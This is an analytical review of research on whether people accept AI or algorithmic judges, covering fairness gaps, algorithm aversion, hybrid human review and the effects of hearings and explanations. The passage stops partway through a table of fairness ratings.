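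The two disputes about purchases are a closer comparison. The case of an online order that never arrived scored 2.54, and the case of poor-quality goods bought in person scored 2.77. Both are ordinary consumer complaints, and neither is especially emotional. But in the second case the buyer met the seller, and the court would have to assess the quality of the goods and what the seller promised. Either difference might make a human seem more useful.

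Fujita and Watamura's d of 0.84 for the difference between interpersonal and institutional disputes is not comparable with the d of 0.53 for human and algorithmic judges in the American study, because the two were calculated differently. Each Japanese respondent rated both kinds of dispute, and Fujita and Watamura divided the gap of 0.24 points by the spread of these individual differences, which is small because most people made a similar distinction. Dividing by the spread between people, as in the American calculation, gives a d of about 0.38. People thus widely agree that a divorce needs a human more than a patent case does, but the difference they see is small.

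### Emotional and typical cases

In December 2024, Fujita and Watamura ran an experiment that varied how emotional and how typical the same 46 disputes seemed. They told some participants that the disputes were common, with established precedents, and others that they were rare and required case-specific judgment. They also described the disputes either as full of strong feelings and personal suffering or as calm disagreements about facts. They expected people to be more likely to favour a human when the disputes seemed emotional and AI when they seemed typical.

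Neither prediction held overall. Fujita and Watamura report no overall effect of emotion or typicality, only a three-way interaction with gender. When the disputes were common, emotional framing moved women towards a human judge (d = 0.74) and men somewhat towards AI (d = 0.31). When the disputes were rare, it made no reliable difference for women or men. They interpret this as a shared preference for human judgment in rare cases. But the lack of a difference between emotional and calm framing does not establish that preference. Establishing it would require people who read about rare disputes to lean further towards a human judge than people who read about common ones.

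Women favored the AI less in the emotional version than in the calm one, but still leaned slightly toward it. Their total scores rose from about 111 in the calm version to 129 in the emotional one. A neutral total would be 138, or 3 for each of the 46 disputes. Women who read the emotional version averaged about 2.8 per dispute.

There are also reasons to doubt that the interaction is real. It is small (partial eta squared = 0.007) and barely significant (p = 0.044). It disappeared when the researchers included everyone who had passed the attention checks, whether or not they had understood the framing. The main analysis excludes 67 percent of the 1,818 people recruited and leaves 206 participants in one group but only 124 to 141 in each of the others. Excluding people for misunderstanding a text after they have read it can undo the benefit of random assignment, because different kinds of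 people may misunderstand each text.

On the new scale, 43 of the 46 disputes averaged below 3, the point labelled "neither". Only divorce, custody and helping someone to commit suicide were on the human side. The article treats 2.5 as the midpoint of this scale as well, so it describes a general preference for humans that the ratings do not show. The difference between the two studies does not necessarily mean that Japanese opinion shifted. The experiment offered a neutral answer and framed the disputes in advance, and its participants were older and included more women. Any of these differences could have moved the averages.

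People's expectations of AI accounted for about twelve times as much variation in their answers as the type of dispute, such as a divorce or a data leak. Expectations had a partial eta squared of 0.252, compared with 0.041 for perceived risks of AI, 0.029 for gender and 0.021 for the type of dispute. Some of this is almost true by definition, since people who think highly of AI will be readier to choose it. The questionnaire also cannot show that raising someone's expectations would make them accept a machine judge.

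### What people mean by a complex case

Fujita and Watamura themselves chose the features of the disputes, but respondents to a survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) brought up complexity unprompted. The survey, conducted in June 2025, used quotas to make its sample of 488 Germans representative by age, gender and education. Respondents read about a tenant and a landlord who take a dispute to court, where a generative AI tool settles it without a human judge. They then rated whether the benefits of such a tool outweigh its risks, and explained why.

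Their average was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly toward the benefits. Many of those who approved expected quicker solutions and less work for the courts. One saw advantages "in simple cases, such as this rental dispute", and another hoped that judges would gain time for more important cases.

The sceptics meant different things by complexity. One argued that the legal system is complicated and takes years of study. Another found the "soft factors" missing and thought them especially important in criminal law. A third worried that AI forces a case into patterns from earlier ones and so overlooks whatever is unusual about it. These objections concern technical difficulty, personal circumstances and rarity, and each would need a different remedy. For example, a better legal database might satisfy the first person but would not address the second person's concern.

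Kieslich and colleagues did not vary the complexity of the dispute or count how many people mentioned it, so the comments show how people reason but not how much complexity affects acceptance. Their results also bear on a suggestion by Yalcin and colleagues that algorithmic judges might win more trust in countries where people think poorly of the courts. Among the German participants, opinions about the fairness of the legal system had no detectable link with acceptance of the AI tool. Acceptance was linked to belief in the fairness of AI, just as expectations of AI mattered in Japan. A comparison between countries could still produce a different result.

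People may also care more about what the machine does in a case than about how complex the case is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, reports that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. An automated judge replaces human judgement whether a divorce is simple or complicated. That could explain why the complexity of the divorce made no detectable difference to how much the automated judge put Americans off going to court.

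### Complexity, stakes, familiarity and conflict

Stakes are the hardest factor to separate from complexity, partly because people often mention the two together. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of two citizens' juries, jurors doubted that AI could handle a task as complicated as criminal justice without human involvement, and they also raised the long-term consequences of a wrong decision. An easier task with the same consequences might have worried them just as much.

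Michel and Siegrist (2026) help to separate some of these features in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*. In March 2025 they asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks, defining AI as advanced technical systems that do what usually requires human intelligence. Respondents rated how objective each task was, how risky errors would be, and how much AI should be involved, from 0 (only a human) to 100 (only AI). Delivering a court judgment had the lowest average rating for AI involvement, at 22, and almost a quarter of respondents wanted no AI in it.

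People rated court judgments and weather forecasts as equally objective, at 63 out of 100, so perceived subjectivity does not explain why they put judging last but gave AI an average share of 62 in forecasting. They rated the risk of errors higher for judgments (71) than for forecasts (41), but risk does not fully explain the ranking either. Medical diagnosis scored almost the same as judging for objectivity (65) and risk (72), yet people gave AI a larger share there, 33. Selecting a job candidate had a risk score of only 53, but AI's share was 26. Perhaps people particularly dislike having a machine decide what someone deserves, although the survey did not cover this.

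The Japanese ratings do not follow the stakes closely either. Large-scale drug trafficking can bring a very long prison sentence, yet respondents wanted a human less for it than for a divorce. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports that the 958 participants in a Dutch experiment rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. This result concerns usefulness rather than trust, but it is a reason not to assume that people always prefer a human when the stakes are higher.

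Outside the courts, *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) compared people's views of AI in several jobs. Participants were least favourable to an AI elementary school teacher, both for development and for use. The second least favoured was an AI lawyer for development and an AI telemarketer for use. Lawyers need more education than elementary school teachers, and telemarketers need far less than either, so acceptance did not simply fall as jobs required more training. However, training is only a rough measure of complexity, since a teacher's work can be harder to put into rules than a lawyer's.

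Familiarity is a further complication. Almost everyone has some idea of how traffic accidents happen and who is usually to blame, while few people have seen a patent claim. Both came out near the AI end in Japan, so familiarity cannot be the only influence. The experiment meant to test typical cases does not separate how common a dispute is from how clear the law is, because its common disputes also had established precedents and standard procedures. Participants who preferred AI for these disputes might have been responding to either factor. Noise disputes between neighbours, for example, can be common without being clear.

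Conflict between the parties may matter most, but none of these studies varied it. The American couple had agreed to separate, the German tenant and landlord had not reached an agreement, and most of the sentences in the Japanese study did not mention whether anyone disputed the facts. The German respondents were mildly positive about the AI tool despite the open conflict, but they weighed its benefits against its risks rather than comparing it with a human judge. The Japanese score of 3.00 for custody does not isolate the effect of conflict either, because a custody dispute also involves high stakes and strong emotion.

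## Psychological explanations of where people want a human

Complexity explains little of why people want a human more for a divorce than for a patent case, and stakes do not fully explain it either. Psychologists have studied similar preferences outside the courts, mostly as algorithm aversion, a preference for human over machine judgment even when the machine does at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented it in 2015. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), they found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms clearly outperformed humans. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred the algorithm under some conditions, and they called this preference algorithm appreciation.

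Later research tries to explain when people prefer a human and when they prefer a machine, and five explanations matter for courts. People may prefer a machine only where it seems more able than a human and nobody needs individual treatment. They may trust machines with objective tasks but not subjective ones. They may fear that a machine will overlook what is unique about them. They may think that something without a full mind should not make moral decisions. Or they may choose whichever judge, human or machine, they expect to treat them better, which matters most when the judge has discretion.

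The first four explanations all predict that people will want a human judge in a custody dispute, so custody cases do little to tell them apart. The cases in the table below do this better. The researchers did not discuss these cases, so the table shows only what their ideas imply.

| Explanation | Tax dispute over ten years of accounts | Life sentence that the law makes mandatory | Whether a painter's work is good enough |
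|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and individual treatment | Machine, if it seems better with figures | Machine, if it seems reliable, since everyone gets the same sentence | Human, if the machine seems worse at judging workmanship |
| Objective task | Machine | Machine | Human |
| Overlooked uniqueness | Either | Either, since the law allows no exceptions | Either |
| Missing mind | Either | Human | Either |
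| Self-interest | Whichever seems more favourable | Either, since the sentence is the same | Whichever seems more favourable |

Technical complexity thus favours the machine under the first two explanations. High stakes usually favour the human, because they make a decision more of a moral matter and give people more to lose if the judge overlooks something. But stakes play no role in the objectivity explanation, and under the first explanation they could favour either, because someone with a lot to lose should want the more able judge, whether human or machine.

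### Ability and individual treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis combining 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and individual treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50), a difference about as large as the extra trust Americans placed in the human judge in the divorce experiments. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks where people prefer AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they prefer humans.

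The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four combinations. After the researchers removed eight outlying results, they were:

| | Individual treatment seems unnecessary | Individual treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The averages in the table come from different studies of different tasks, so they do not show how preferences would change if people came to believe that AI is better than judges at court work. If the averages did predict such changes, people would switch from preferring a human to preferring AI for calculating interest on a debt, which would move from the bottom left of the table to the top left. They would still prefer a human for sentencing, which would move from the bottom right to the top right.

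Applying them to courts is also risky because none of the included articles has a title about courts, although one studies parole and another police decisions. The newest articles date from 2022, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about attitudes since ChatGPT. Results also varied a lot among similar tasks. Even in the top left of the table, the researchers' 80 percent prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so people would still prefer a human for some of these tasks.

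Individual treatment resembles legal discretion, but people may want it even where the law allows no discretion. A driver who overstayed a parking limit because of a medical emergency may want someone to listen even if the fine is automatic. A court could therefore meet resistance if it automated every task that involves no legal discretion.

### Objective tasks and unique people

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with more subjective tasks. Lee (2018) similarly found that people thought an algorithm as fair as a human manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. If the same holds in court, people would favour software for calculating maintenance and a human for deciding whether a parent is fit to have custody.

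Michel and Siegrist's Swiss respondents do not fit this explanation well, since they rated court judgments as objective as weather forecasts but wanted far less AI in the judgments. Qin and colleagues' supplement raises further doubts. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each of 93 decision contexts involved. People still leaned slightly towards humans for highly analytical tasks that did not call for individual treatment (d = −0.20).

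Emotion made little difference once the researchers took AI's perceived ability into account. Where AI seemed more capable than humans, the average was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Where AI did not seem more capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. But an analytical task is not always objective, since a judge may reason carefully when choosing among several sentences the law permits. These results therefore weaken the objectivity explanation but do not refute it.

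The third explanation is that people expect AI to overlook their unique characteristics. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed it after studying medical patients, who resisted AI partly for this reason. In MIT's account, Jackson Lu, a co-author of the 2025 meta-analysis, similarly says that people like to see themselves as unique and think AI works by rote. In court, people might fear that a machine will treat them as an average member of some group.

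In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) tested part of this idea in six experiments with 2,664 people. Participants predicted how human and computer judges would decide cases on limited evidence, either a witness's testimony about the individual or a base rate (a statistic about how common something is in a group). If people think machines ignore individuals, they should expect a computer to rely on the statistic and give the witness little weight.

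In the first four experiments, participants expected the computer judge to convict more readily than a human judge with either kind of evidence. A later experiment also asked about rewarding someone for suspected helpful behaviour, and participants again expected the computer to act more readily on the evidence. They seem to have expected a human to hesitate where a machine would not. A defendant could reasonably dislike this lack of hesitation even if the machine took full account of the witness. The experiments do not settle whether people think a machine would understand a defendant's life, since testimony about what someone did reveals little about their circumstances.

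### Thinking, feeling and moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested whether people object to machines because machines lack a full human mind. In one experiment, 240 people from the United States and Canada read about parole decisions. Half read that a supercomputer called CompNet made the decisions, and half read that a committee of experts and community representatives did. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, giving CompNet an average of 1.80 and the committee 3.42 (d = 1.61).

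Participants also rated the decision-makers' ability to think and feel. CompNet scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability these beliefs explained. Beliefs about thinking explained about half of the gap, beliefs about feeling explained only about a tenth, and neither explained the rest. Participants doubted CompNet's ability to do either, and their doubts about thinking explained more of the gap, so the common summary that people object because machines think but do not feel is misleading here.

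In an experiment about a military drone strike, by contrast, beliefs about the computer's ability to feel explained much more than beliefs about its ability to think. But the text had told participants that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When the researchers removed this description, the two kinds of belief mattered about equally. Mediation analysis also cannot rule out that people first dislike the idea of a machine deciding parole and then rate its mental abilities lower as a result.

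Bigman and Gray tested more directly whether people accept a machine more when it seems to feel. They gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. People's average rating of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but they found it no more acceptable as a decision-maker. By contrast, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an earlier Japanese experiment in which a robot judge showed empathy towards the defendant and participants trusted it as much as a human judge.

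The article's own experiments tested whether jurors prefer a human judge's advice when a case calls for sympathy. In December 2023, 1,735 Japanese adults acted as jurors in the trial of a woman who had strangled her husband. In one version he had regularly abused her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. The judge and the AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Jurors were more lenient towards the abused woman, but they did not side more with the judge than with the AI in either version. The second experiment, about a defendant who killed a mother with terminal cancer, also found no preference.

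This is evidence against the idea that people distrust AI whenever compassion matters, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded more than half of the participants in the first experiment for failing at least one of three attention questions. The jurors also made the final decision themselves, so they could adopt whichever recommendation matched their own view, and people who accept advice from an AI may still object to letting it decide.

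People may also worry about a machine's values. In four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that people expect such advisers to focus more than human advisers on the best overall consequences, and that they distrust advisers who do. A judge who reasoned this way might punish someone harshly to deter others, so a defendant could object even to a machine that felt compassion.

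Strong evidence of ability can outweigh these objections. Bigman and Gray asked people whether a doctor or a computer should decide on risky surgery for a child. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent chose the computer. The share was 72 percent when the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent. But in another experiment, where each participant rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no difference to its acceptability.

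Litigants are more like the participants in the second experiment because they usually deal with one court and cannot compare its record with a machine's. Courts also rarely have a measure as clear as a surgical success rate, since there may be no agreed way to tell whether a custody ruling was correct. High stakes could therefore lead people to prefer a machine in principle but still want a human in practice.

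### Discretion and self-interest

In most of these studies, participants are asked about imaginary decisions that have no consequences for them. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) instead used a public good game with real payoffs, in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each player is tempted to hold back.

Participants played in groups of five, reshuffled in each of 20 rounds. Four players in each group received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. For every point contributed, the project returned half a point to each of the four, so the contributor lost half a point while the four together received two. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 broke the rule and chose whether the computer or the fifth player, an outside observer, would punish them. Players were paid for one randomly drawn round, at 3.7 cents a point.

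The experiment had three versions:

| Version | What players knew about the penalty | Computer | Human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One table set it; a player who contributed 100 lost 95 points | Applied the table | Applied the table |
| Two possible penalties | Two tables; the same player lost either 95 or 150 points | Picked a table at random, with equal odds | Chose a table |
| Unknown | They would lose some points | Set a penalty that players could not predict | Set a penalty that players could not predict |

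Withholding 100 points earned a player only 50, so breaking the rule by that much brought no net gain under either table. Players still contributed only about 160 to 166 points on average, with no significant difference between the versions.

Violators preferred the computer when the severity of the penalty was uncertain and their violation was large. Self-interest could explain this. With two possible penalties, a player who had contributed 100 would lose 122.5 points on average by choosing the computer. The human observer was the better choice only if the player thought a lenient penalty more likely than not. A player who had held back 10 points might have more reason to hope for leniency than one who had kept everything. Embarrassment at facing a person could also explain the pattern.

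The observers were generally reluctant to hand the punishment over to the computer, but did so more often when a table dictated the penalty, since delegating then gave up no influence over the result. The British judges were similarly willing to automate routine orders while keeping evaluation for themselves.

Players rated human and computer penalties as similarly fair, with one exception. When the observer could choose between two penalties and picked the milder one, players rated it fairer than the same kind of penalty the computer picked at random. They also rated a severe human penalty as less fair when the observer had discretion than when the table fixed it. People seem to credit a human for mercy and blame them for harshness mainly when the human had a choice. If this carries over to courts, replacing judges would matter most where they have discretion, because people might not see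 a machine's lenient sentence as merciful.

The game's result may not carry over to real courts. Its penalties were worth only a few euros, and in the versions with known penalties the computer only looked up the penalty in a table or drew one at random, without assessing anyone's conduct as an AI judge would. The players also knew they had broken the rule, whereas a real defendant may be innocent.

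People may also choose a decision-maker for one reason and judge its decisions on other grounds. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment on who should redistribute money between people. More than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human, although concern about human bias did not drive the choice. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings mainly followed their own material interests and ideas of fairness. They tolerated explainable departures from their ideals but reacted strongly against decisions that fitted no principle of fairness.

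Self-interest makes the court surveys harder to interpret because they often don't specify which side the respondent is on. If people expect a computer judge to convict more readily, a defendant should tend to want a human judge and a victim might want the computer. An average across respondents who imagine different roles could hide both preferences.

### Acceptance after everyday use of AI

The explanations lead to different predictions about whether resistance will last. If people mainly doubt a machine's ability, their resistance should fade as they use better AI. If they want individual treatment, or think moral decisions need a human mind, even excellent software may not change their view.

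*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) supports the first prediction. It is a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer research, covering 440 effect sizes and 76,142 people. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but this aversion weakened over time, especially in judgments of competence, where it approached zero in the most recent years. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. But people responded more negatively to AI in public safety than in business, and courts may resemble public safety more.

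The two large meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than algorithms. Both teams compared studies that differ in many other ways, so neither finding is secure.

Swiss acceptance of AI decisions fell after ChatGPT's release. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They defined AI as software that learns from data, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars, and asked about seven kinds of decision, including whether to release a prisoner. Across all seven, the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent. The share who found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from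 24 to 30 percent.

Prisoner release was among the least accepted uses in both surveys, along with hiring and ending a patient's therapy. By 2023, about 40 percent wanted only humans to make such high-impact decisions. Yet two-thirds of all answers favoured some combination of human and AI.

By then, about 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT, but only 15 percent used it regularly. Each survey had different respondents, so the results do not show that using AI made anyone more sceptical. News coverage of AI also tripled over the period, and many people had heard about the technology without using it. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among university graduates and fell among people with less education.

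In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some participants direct exposure to generative AI, and their attitudes towards it became more positive. Using AI may therefore reassure people, even if hearing about it worries them. But the experiment measured general attitudes to the technology, and someone who likes it for writing emails may still not want it to decide a custody case.

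People still prefer human judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report research with 7,651 participants showing that people perceive machine adjudication as less fair than human judging.

Doubts about AI's ability to apply legal rules are becoming harder to justify. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly and disregarded sympathy, which was legally irrelevant. Students in the earlier experiment had done much the same, but sympathy influenced the judges. People who mainly want a judge to apply the law accurately have reason to welcome this result, but those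 who hope a judge will respond to them as individuals may take it as an argument for keeping a human.

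## What a human reviewer, a hearing or a reason adds to perceived fairness

A court that automates decisions can do little about people's psychological reasons for wanting a human, but it can change the procedure by having a judge review the machine's output, letting the parties speak, or explaining the result to them. Researchers compare these options by their effect on the human-AI fairness gap, which is how much fairer people rate a human judge's procedure than a machine's.

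People do not always see human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found conflicting results across fourteen studies that compared the two. In one, people thought an algorithm would decide university admissions more fairly than humans would. For legal decisions, however, many studies have found that people prefer a human.

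### One litigant, two kinds of judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured the gap in two vignette experiments. In September 2020, they recruited a representative sample of 1,710 Americans for the first. In every story, John Smith, aged 25, asks for something and does not get it. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he believes the lens is smudged. In another, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the last, he wants a lighter sentence for manslaughter after he robbed a bank and a teller died of a heart attack.

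The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Across three stories, this made 24 versions, and each participant read one. The stories described both kinds of judge favourably. In the bail story, for example, the human judges were "very experienced", the algorithm used advanced statistics and machine learning, and both were said to predict John's behaviour very accurately.

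Participants still rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, in March 2021, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points.

To compare these gaps with the ones in the divorce experiments, we need the spread of the ratings. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the second experiment this gives:

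Standard deviation = 0.050 × √5,010 / 2 ≈ 1.77

d = 0.578 / 1.77 ≈ 0.33

The first experiment's effect size is about d = 0.24. Both figures are well below the 0.53 for trust in the American divorce experiments. Praising the algorithm's accuracy may have narrowed the gap, or people may distrust a machine more readily than they call it unfair.

### Refunds, bail and prison

The first experiment also allows a comparison between tasks. The averages below come from the researchers' regression, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

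| Proceeding | What John could lose | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $2,500 | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | Freedom until the trial | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | Up to ten more years in prison | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The type of proceeding mattered more than the type of judge. People thought it fairer for an algorithm to send John to prison for the maximum term than for a human to refuse him a refund. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which decided the refund dispute. The refusal may also have seemed wrong to them, because John had tried to wipe the smudge off and had sent photographs.

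The gap grows with the stakes, but the increase is not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence that the gap depends on the proceeding. That is correct, but it does not show that the gap is constant. The sentencing gap is 0.20 points larger than the refund gap, with a standard error of 0.23, so the data are compatible with a sentencing gap from 0.25 points smaller than the refund gap to 0.65 points larger. Even a clear difference would not show that the stakes were responsible, because the tasks also involve different kinds of judgment. The refund depends on the condition of an object, bail on a prediction, and the sentence partly on how much John is to blame.

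*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes two studies of other official decisions that point in different directions. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people thought algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, as in a decision to bring criminal charges. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees thought humans fairer at complex tasks that are hard to quantify and algorithms fairer at simple ones. In Nagtegaal's study, the fairness rating for a human working with an algorithm fell between the two, with no detectable difference from a human alone.

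### Speaking to a machine

In the versions with a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. According to the text, this allowed the algorithm to evaluate his "credibility and emotions". In the versions without a hearing, the judge, human or machine, decided from the file.

A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, even though a machine does not listen as a person does. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research showing that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the rules do not fit. For instance, people rate a computer more favorably when that same computer collects the rating. Some participants may also have valued the hearing because it gave the algorithm more information.

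The researchers also made the decision interpretable in some versions. In these, the judge followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if the facts had been different. In the other versions, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. Interpretability raised ratings by 0.31 points in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second.

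A hearing and interpretability also made the human judge seem fairer. In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, and interpretability added 0.34 and 0.26. The differences between these gains are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that either feature helps the algorithm more. The estimated gap between human and algorithm is 0.65 points if everyone gets a hearing and 0.52 if nobody does.

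The researchers propose closing the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges through "algorithmic offsetting", which depends on giving litigants before an algorithm something that litigants before a human judge lack. A hearing and an interpretable decision together add roughly 0.59 points (0.29 + 0.30), about the size of the gap. In the second experiment, people's ratings of an algorithm with both features did not differ detectably from their ratings of a human judge with neither.

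This comparison is realistic only for some cases. Suppose a busy court decides the painter's claim for 800 euros on paper, in a few lines that neither side understands. A machine that let both sides speak and showed its calculation might seem just as fair. But a defendant facing prison usually has a hearing already, so the machine would add much less.

Interpretability can also help people game the algorithm. A driver who learns that the machine fines flashy cars more heavily could paint a red car black and keep speeding. The researchers note that this is a danger mainly when the algorithm relies on proxies, such as a car's colour, instead of what the law regulates, such as its speed.

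### Accuracy, thoroughness and voice

To find out why people thought the algorithm less fair, the researchers asked about four beliefs. Participants rated whether John felt he had a good chance to put his arguments, whether the judge understood his perspective, and whether the judge considered all the relevant facts. They also estimated how often the judge decides correctly, from 0 to 100 percent of the time. A mediation analysis of the second experiment then estimated how much of the gap each belief accounts for:

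| Belief | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| John's opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |
| The judge's understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Accuracy | 29.3% |

The total gap in this analysis was 0.594 points. People's lower opinion of the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 0.174 points, or 29.3 percent, of it.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia infer that the gap has more to do with "hard" qualities, in which machines can improve, than with "soft" ones, in which humans may have a lasting advantage. They expect the gap to shrink, or even reverse, where algorithms prove more accurate. However, participants had read that the algorithm was highly accurate and still rated it lower, so a court would need to do more than assure people that its software is accurate.

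The hearing clearly raised people's ratings, so they do care about speaking. The small share for voice may mean only that they thought John had about as much opportunity to speak before the algorithm as before the human, which is what the text told them.

Like Bigman and Gray's parole experiment, the analysis cannot rule out that people first dislike the idea of a machine judge and then call such a judge inaccurate and careless. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities but not for a general dislike of machines.

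### A judge who reviews the recommendation

Neither experiment included a hybrid procedure, in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia later tested one with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach in the 2026 research with 7,651 participants. They again used sentencing, bail and arbitration, and compared a human, an algorithm and the hybrid. In the human and hybrid versions, they also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

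The hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was brief. This result combines the three kinds of proceeding, so it does not show whether a brief review reassures people as much about a prison sentence as about a refund.

In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) similarly found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, both in their procedure and in how they treated people. Participants viewed hybrid decisions much as they did human ones.

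In some studies, people rated a process involving AI below a purely human one even when a human oversaw it or made the decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* includes a 2020 study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. In the American survey by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, people preferred a judge without AI to one who used it as a supplement. In the British tribunal experiments, an AI summary of the documents made the process seem far less fair, even though the judge made the decision.

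The British result is the hardest to reconcile with the hybrid court result. The two tools are used at different points in a case. A recommendation gives the judge an opinion to accept or reject, and people can imagine the judge checking it against the file. But the judge may read a summary instead of the file. People might therefore accept a machine that advises the judge but object to one that could keep the judge from reading what they wrote. The studies also used different questions and different participants, so this explanation should be tested directly by having the same people rate both tools.

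### Who the human reassures

Chen and colleagues report that the hybrid procedure, which added a human reviewer, closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Earlier presentations of the research described the racial difference in other ways. In September 2025, the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics announced a seminar on the research, which then consisted of one experiment with about 4,800 observations (ACLE, 2025). According to the announcement, the gap between human and machine was smaller among Black participants than among White participants. By March 2026, Chen and colleagues had added a second experiment and instead emphasised that Black participants rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did.

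These descriptions can all be true at the same time. For example, White participants might rate the human court 5.0, the hybrid 5.0 and the machine 4.2, while Black participants rate them 4.6, 4.4 and 4.1. The gap between human and machine would then be smaller among Black participants (0.5 against 0.8), they would rate the hybrid lower than White participants do, and the hybrid would close only part of their gap. But the change of emphasis is a reason for caution, because researchers can divide participants by race, politics or both, and a difference within a small subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one in the whole sample.

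If the difference is real, it may be because a human's final say reassures people only if they trust the human. Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic enforcement, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, fits this explanation. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. But in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others overall, partly because they thought the procedures were more accurate. Race therefore has no consistent effect across these studies, and a court should not assume that a reviewer who satisfies the average respondent will satisfy every group.

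### More human work, higher ratings

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had earlier found that people do care how much work the human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked about three scenarios involving public officials. In these scenarios, a police officer decides whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, a school board decides whom to admit, and an immigration officer decides where to place refugees. Each participant read all three, always with the same division of labour between human and machine.

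There were four such divisions. In the human version, the official analysed the material without software. With high involvement, an algorithm made a prediction, but the official always carried out a separate analysis as well. With low involvement, the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the official only sometimes analysed the case. In the machine version, nobody could override the algorithm. The average fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale, were:

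| Decision | Human | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
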